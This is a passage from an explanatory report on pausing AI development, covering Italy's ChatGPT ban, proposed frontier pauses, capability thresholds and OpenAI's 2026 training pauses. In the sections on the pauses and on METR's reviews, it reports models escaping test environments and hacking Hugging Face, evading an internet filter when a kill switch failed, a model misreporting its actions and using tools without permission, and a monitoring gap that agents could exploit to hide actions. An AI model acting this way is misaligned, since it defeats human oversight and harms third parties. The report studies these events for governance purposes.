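The study's findings on trading are more plausible. The gap between what buyers offered and what sellers asked for Italian shares widened during the block, which usually means that some traders know more than others. It widened most for companies with few professional or foreign investors and little analyst coverage. This fits the study's explanation that small Italian investors had been using ChatGPT to understand company news.

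Bertomeu criticised the Garante for acting without consulting the people affected or weighing costs and benefits. The leak gave the Garante some reason to act quickly. But its complaints about training data and children concerned practices that had continued since ChatGPT's launch four months earlier, so taking a few more weeks to consult on those would have added little harm.

### How the fine failed in court

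The Garante kept investigating after ChatGPT returned. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for breaking the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and ordered a new six-month information campaign. The violations included failing to report the March 2023 leak to the Garante, lacking a legal basis for training when ChatGPT launched, and mishandling the earlier campaign.

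On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the whole decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with a base in one EU country answers mainly to that country's data protection authority. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, while the Italian case was under way. The court held that the Garante should then have transferred the case to Ireland (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations that had ended by then, but the court found no legal basis for treating them differently from ongoing ones.

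Legal scholars criticise this reasoning in *Establish, Then Escape?*. They doubt that the Irish authority can punish OpenAI for what it did when it launched ChatGPT, because the company had no base in Ireland then. If they are right, a company could escape all penalties for its early conduct by opening an EU office before any authority reaches a decision. Cross-Border Data Forum reported just after the judgment that the Garante might still appeal, and that no other European authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch.

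The emergency block achieved more than the formal case. OpenAI changed its service within weeks of the block, whereas three years of proceedings led to a fine that the court cancelled. The court also noted that EU law still lets any national authority take provisional measures if it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. After this ruling, one may find it easier to block a chatbot temporarily than to fine its developer.

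### When a ban works as leverage

In early 2025 the Garante took a similar measure against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that people had downloaded millions of times within days. It restricted the two companies behind the service from processing Italian users' data (Garante, 2026). This time the companies did not engage with the GDPR's requirements, and the ban was still in force in March 2026. It may have protected Italians who would otherwise have used the chatbot, but it did not get the companies to change it.

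A ban gives a regulator leverage only if the company wants to come back and can afford to meet the conditions. OpenAI had reason to return because it already had paying subscribers and other European authorities were starting to investigate it. Most of what the Garante wanted was also cheap to provide.

Ireland's authority has put the same kind of pressure on companies that train AI models. In August 2024 it went to court to stop the social network X from using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. In June 2024, Meta had agreed to pause its plans to train models on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. During the pause, the authority asked for an EU-wide opinion on how privacy law applies to training AI, which European regulators adopted that December. Meta resumed its plans in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object and better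 protection for personal data.

Meta's pause lasted nearly a year, far longer than Italy's block on ChatGPT, and produced guidance that applied to other companies too. It was also easier to sustain because it delayed the training of future models and did not take away a service people were already using. Facebook and Instagram users therefore had no reason to look for a way around it.

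## How would a frontier AI pause differ from the earlier cases?

Most proposals to pause frontier AI resemble Meta's pause in Europe, because they would stop companies from building more capable systems but would leave existing ones alone. Most would probably last much longer, though, and they would bind competing companies and countries. OpenAI set a small precedent in 2026, when it twice halted some of its own training.

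### Four proposals for a ban

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and governments to impose one if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

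More than 31,000 people signed the letter calling for an AI pause of at least six months. As Fortune (2023) pointed out, the letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause. Its scope was also hard to apply, because a laboratory finds out how powerful a model is only by training it. The letter also set no maximum length for the pause.

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement calls for a ban on developing *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost all mental work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. These are exit conditions of a kind, but the statement does not specify which scientists count, how many must agree or how to measure public support. A determined minority of experts could keep the ban in force for decades. Some signatories may want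 that, since it leaves developers to prove that superintelligence is safe.

A treaty would need much more detail. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide limit on the computing power used for advanced AI and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would also restrict research that advances frontier AI or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues wanted these limits to be as narrow as possible so that companies could still build specialised AI. The agreement would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous.

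The fourth proposal is a lawsuit that four campaign groups filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The practices they call unlawful include building AI that improves itself (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026).

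| Proposal | Scope | Exit condition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Voluntary, with governments to step in if needed |
| Statement, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | None specified |
| Draft treaty, 2025 | Frontier AI development and some research | When conditions are no longer catastrophically dangerous | International inspection and measures against violators |
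| Lawsuit, 2026 | New models from five companies | When the companies can address the risks | Court order |

The lawsuit has the strongest enforcement, since a company that defies a court order faces penalties. Its reach is also the narrowest, because a Californian judge cannot bind a laboratory in Beijing. As Slashdot's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026) summarises the exit condition, the judge would also have to decide when a company had dealt with risks that experts still dispute.

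Two other sets of lawsuits seek something closer to graduated rules, which would let development continue under conditions. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values, though there is no agreed test for that yet.

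### Tiers based on size and tiers based on ability

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as scoring people for their social behaviour, and sets conditions for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that lawmakers had postponed these conditions to December 2027 and August 2028.

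The Act has separate tiers for general-purpose models. As adopted, it presumes that a model belongs in the top tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce any serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act sets no level of ability at which the developer must automatically stop training.

A limit on computing power is easy to apply because a company can calculate how much it will use before training starts. But computing power measures the size of a training run rather than the danger of the resulting model. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every year. After five years, a company could stay under a fixed limit and still build a model that would need 32 times the limit today. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues similarly that if a treaty controls only computing power,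 progress continues through better data and algorithms.

AI companies have instead written frameworks that tie safeguards to what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, sets a "critical" threshold for hacking ability. On 7 August 2026, after testing an unreleased model called Astra, the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached this threshold. *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (Li, 2026) reports that the company stopped internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements but kept testing the model.

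A model that may have crossed OpenAI's highest threshold faced new conditions and a partial stop. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. In practice, the threshold worked like a permit that the company issued to itself. One good detail of its design was that OpenAI acted because it could not rule out the danger, without waiting for proof.

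### Two pauses in training

In July 2026 two of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were apparently looking for material that would help them complete an internal test. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both the attack and Astra's test results as reasons.

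The pause covered *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reports that OpenAI stopped this training for two weeks for the newest models it planned to release. It then restarted some of the work but kept its largest planned run on hold. Meanwhile, it used smaller runs to observe how models behaved and check its safeguards, and it expanded its monitoring, which used about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored.

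In a second incident on 20 September, an internal research model found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the internet, and the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as quoted in Yonhap's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026). It restarted training on 1 October, less than a week after the pause became public.

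During that week, OpenAI had teams of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found flaws nobody at the company had known about. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed these flaws and barred internet access. The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, which its developers have since repaired.

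The condition for ending the pause, however, was OpenAI's own confidence, which outsiders could not check. They learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. Readers quoted by 刘 asked what evidence the public would see and whether a laboratory might one day cite safety to explain away a disappointing training run. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did so, but outsiders could not have known if it had.

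### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools even when that might be unsafe (Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

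This halt applied to one release under one company's standards. It did not stop OpenAI from training other models, and the company said it would focus on making future, more capable ones safer. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026) reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

The decision is still good evidence that test results can lead a company to stop a product. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks and at writing, so poor performance is unlikely to have been the real reason. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to go ahead. According to 刘, OpenAI's revenue for the three months to June was $6.7 billion, while its rival Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion.

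This case is weaker evidence that such standards would stop a dangerous model. Jain compared GPT-6.1 Astra with the previous model, which can reveal a sudden decline in trustworthiness. If each new model were much more capable than the last but no more trustworthy, each would pass the same comparison while the possible damage grew. Astra's faults were also the kind that tests can find, because a model that lies about small things in a test leaves a record of what it actually did.

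### What METR found when it checked a company's safety case

Graduated rules for AI depend on measuring the danger correctly. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, examined one such measurement in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). A model is *misaligned* if it pursues aims that its developers and users do not want. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low.

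METR thought this was probably right, but mostly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version lowered METR's opinion of the company's monitoring.

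This is a serious problem for a system of tiers. If a model is safe mainly because its abilities are limited, that reason disappears as models improve, which is when accurate measurement matters most. The NIH had an easier task in 1976 because it could assign an experiment to a tier based on which organism the DNA came from, and the DNA could not behave differently when tested.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring. Reuters reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. Both reviews show that outsiders with enough access can find faults that a company missed. In virus research, by contrast, no independent reviewer checked the proposals that NIH chose not to refer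 for review.

### Five differences from the earlier cases

| Feature | Genetic engineering, 1974 | Virus research, 2014 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | A small field of laboratories | Laboratories with US government funding | A few very large companies, in rival countries |
| Visibility | Publishing would reveal a breach | Scientists described their plans in grant proposals | Data centres are visible, but the work inside them is not |
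| Rivalry | Mostly for scientific credit | Mostly for scientific credit | For revenue, and between the United States and China |
| Can harm be undone? | Not if a dangerous organism spread | Not if a virus caused a pandemic | A company can withdraw a service, but not a copied model |
| Does safety research need the paused activity? | Partly | Mostly not | Partly |

**The small number of actors** favours a pause more than any other feature of frontier AI. The campaigners' lawsuit names only five companies, and a regulator could meet all the firms at the American frontier in one room. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* adds that few people can currently push the frontier forward and that they need a lot of computing power to test their ideas. It also predicts that companies will automate much of this research, which would make monitoring human experts less useful.

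The NIH could enforce its rules on biologists by withholding grants. Frontier AI companies are far richer than any biology department and do not depend on such grants, so a government that wanted the same power over them would have to create it, perhaps by licensing large data centres or chip sales.

Frontier AI development is also hard to observe. A park ranger can see a drone, and a biologist who ran a forbidden experiment in 1974 could not publish it without revealing the violation, but a company can earn money from a model without disclosing how it was trained. Inspectors could find a large data centre from its buildings and power supply, but they could not tell from outside whether it was doing a forbidden training run or serving millions of chatbot users.

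Research is even harder to monitor, because an idea for a better algorithm can be written in a notebook. Scher and colleagues therefore want a treaty to cover research that would make violations harder to detect. One example is research on training a model across many small, scattered groups of computers, which would leave no large data centre for inspectors to find.

On **rivalry**, companies and governments have taken different public positions. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, joined other industry leaders in September in asking for slower development (The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026)). Altman told employees that he might coordinate a voluntary pause with competitors. In August he had said that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". OpenAI's two training pauses show that a company can stop alone for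 days or weeks. Stopping alone for a year would be a much greater sacrifice, because its customers and investors could move to a competitor that had carried on.

**Whether harm can be undone** depends on the kind of harm. Italy showed that a company can withdraw a chatbot from a country within a day. Nobody can recall a model whose files people have downloaded, or undo a theft it helped commit. The harm that worries most supporters of a pause is the permanent loss of human control.

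Earlier debates often missed that an AI model can cause harm before its release. The July 2026 attack began during testing and the September 2026 escape began during training, so rules that apply only when a company releases a model would have come too late for both. AI resembles virus research in this respect, since an accident can start in the laboratory.

The last feature is **whether safety research needs more capable models**. OpenAI's pauses suggest that some safety research does and some doesn't. The company could test its restricted environments and monitoring with models it already had, and it found important flaws within days. But it could not have discovered GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty without building that model. A pause therefore gives researchers a good opportunity to improve containment, but a poorer one to learn how the next generation of models will behave.

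### A comparison from 2015

Grace compared the 1975 Asilomar conference with AI safety work in 2015 to see whether people had ever dealt successfully with a problem with the same discouraging features. Some of those features concerned the danger, such as whether it was new and complex and whether respected scientists took it seriously. Others concerned the response, such as whether it was useful for anything else, gave early feedback and began at least 15 years before the expected harm.

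Grace found that AI's novelty posed a harder problem than that of recombinant bacteria, because doctors knew how to deal with a new disease but nobody had experience of being governed by machines. This is still true. The incidents of 2026 were more familiar because they looked like ordinary hacking. OpenAI could respond with ordinary security measures such as cutting off internet access. This is somewhat reassuring, but more capable systems may fail in less familiar ways.

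A lack of support from eminent scientists no longer separates AI from recombinant DNA. In 2015 Grace wrote that AI researchers rarely led efforts against AI risk, while the 1974 letter's signatories included many leading molecular biologists. But the 2025 statement's signatories include five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time, according to AI Safety Newsletter. The heads of two leading companies have also asked for a slowdown. There is still disagreement about how large the danger is, as there was at Asilomar.

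Grace thought the risks from recombinant DNA and AI were about equally hard to assess, because people were speculating about both. Recombinant DNA looked safer each year as laboratories made millions of clones without harm, but AI developers have since reported attacks that their systems carried out unprompted. These incidents are far from a catastrophe, but they are evidence that loss of control is more than hypothetical.

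Grace also asked whether precautions would be worth having if the danger turned out to be imaginary. Most of the precautions around Asilomar would not be, apart from better laboratory safety. AI safety work may be more useful in that case. The exercise that led OpenAI to the flaw in Brotli helped protect software unrelated to AI, and a company that can monitor its agents can also trust them with more work. A ban on training has no such side benefit, so its value depends much more on the danger being real.

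The Berg committee asked for a pause before anyone had reported an accident, but AI companies have already had accidents, so nobody can now call these precautions 15 years early.

### The case for stopping now

Supporters of a pause argue both that a large enough mistake would be permanent and that nobody can reliably tell in advance which model will cause it. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI, wrote in TIME that the key thresholds may not be obvious and that a laboratory might cross one without noticing. He refused to sign the open letter because he thought a six-month pause was far too little.

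Imperfect tests worry people because the chance of missing a dangerous model grows with the number of such models built. Suppose that a company's tests catch nine out of ten dangerous models, and that each test result is independent. If companies build ten dangerous models over the years, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%. That risk might be acceptable for faulty toasters, but not if a single failure would be catastrophic, which is the situation where the earlier worked example favoured a ban.

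Opponents can reply that nobody knows whether any of the ten models could cause such a disaster. They can also point out that OpenAI noticed and contained its September escape, and that its tests caught GPT-6.1 Astra. This is a fair answer to anyone who says that tests are useless, but it does little to address the dangers that tests miss, which are the subject of METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods.

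The same calculation is awkward for supporters of a short pause. If companies resume after six months with the same tests and plans, the 65% is only delayed. A pause reduces the danger if people use it to improve the tests or the models. The 2023 letter included such a plan, asking companies to write shared safety rules and submit to audits, but six months was very little time to do it.

### The case against a general pause

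Critics' first concern is that a pause would move development elsewhere. According to Yonhap, President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", was leading China by a lot and would stay ahead. If the five companies in the lawsuit stopped and Chinese companies did not, the most advanced development would move to laboratories where American courts and inspectors have no authority.

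Frontier training needs huge data centres, so moving it abroad is much harder than turning on a VPN, and a national pause would buy at least some time. How much depends on how close the nearest foreign competitor is. An agreement between the United States and China would address foreign competition directly. But Scher and colleagues admit that methods for detecting secret violations would not prevent open ones. If governments suspected a secret project to build superintelligence, they might have to choose between trusting the treaty and abandoning it to build their own.

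The second objection is that companies could keep buying chips during a ban on training. Suppose a company's computing power doubles every year and a ban lasts two years. The first model after the ban could use four times as much computing power as the last one before it. Without the ban, the company would probably have built a model in between, which testers could have studied. A pause could therefore replace two moderate increases in computing power with one large one, and testers would have less experience to prepare them for it.

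This argument is sound against a ban that ends all at once, but much weaker against one that ends in steps, with a cap that rises only after each new generation has passed its tests. Koh and Sanguanmoo proposed a similar adaptive speed limit. A treaty could also limit the chips themselves. Very short pauses avoid the problem almost entirely, because a company adds few chips in two weeks.

Critics also say that a pause would stop people from learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo made this argument against the 2023 letter, and the case of GPT-6.1 Astra supports it, since researchers found that model's faults by examining it. But researchers would still have plenty to study during a pause at the frontier. METR and Redwood found important weaknesses in systems that already existed, and many questions about current models remain unanswered. The loss of learning would become more serious as a pause went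 on and researchers had less left to learn from current models.

### Agreeing in advance when to stop

Some people want companies or governments to agree on thresholds in advance and stop development only when a model reaches one, rather than pause now or continue without restrictions. Such a rule burdens companies little until then, and they can agree to it before anyone knows who will have to stop first. It also avoids the weakness of the Swiss moratorium on GM crops, whose supporters never said which findings would end it.

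It is hard to decide whether a model has reached the threshold. A company that measures its own models has a reason to find that they fall just short, and a threshold written years earlier may no longer fit the danger. In the case of Astra, OpenAI announced the inconvenient result itself, which is mildly encouraging, but it then decided alone which safeguards were enough.

An agreement could fix some of this with provisions that people have already tried separately:

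- Outside testers would have the kind of access that METR and Redwood had at OpenAI, and would confirm that the company had fixed any faults.
- A company would have to act when it could not rule out a dangerous ability, as OpenAI did with Astra.
- Thresholds would apply during training and internal testing as well as before release.
- The agreement would state in advance what evidence lets work resume, and the company would publish that evidence.

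None of this would make the tests more accurate. If a model can hide an ability from its testers, an agreed threshold fails in the same way as a private one. A supporter of an immediate ban would say that this is the whole problem, and that objection is hard to answer at the highest levels of capability. At today's levels, METR's best guess was that the risk remained low, which leaves the conditional approach some margin for error.

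### International talks

No government has agreed to pause frontier AI, but several have started to discuss its dangers. In September 2026 Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about these dangers and coordinate on safety. They met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account of the meeting that AI should remain under human control.

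*We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out a more specific proposal from Britain, which will use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and beneficial uses of AI. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of it.

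The compact would not pause anything, but it fits the first part of the route that Scher and colleagues suggest, in which countries begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and work up to a full agreement. They note that arms control has usually developed this way, and that countries can begin before there is enough political support for a ban. Disclosure would be useful even if no ban followed. Under a strict version of the compact, a company that paused training after an escape would have to tell other governments what had happened and when it planned to restart.
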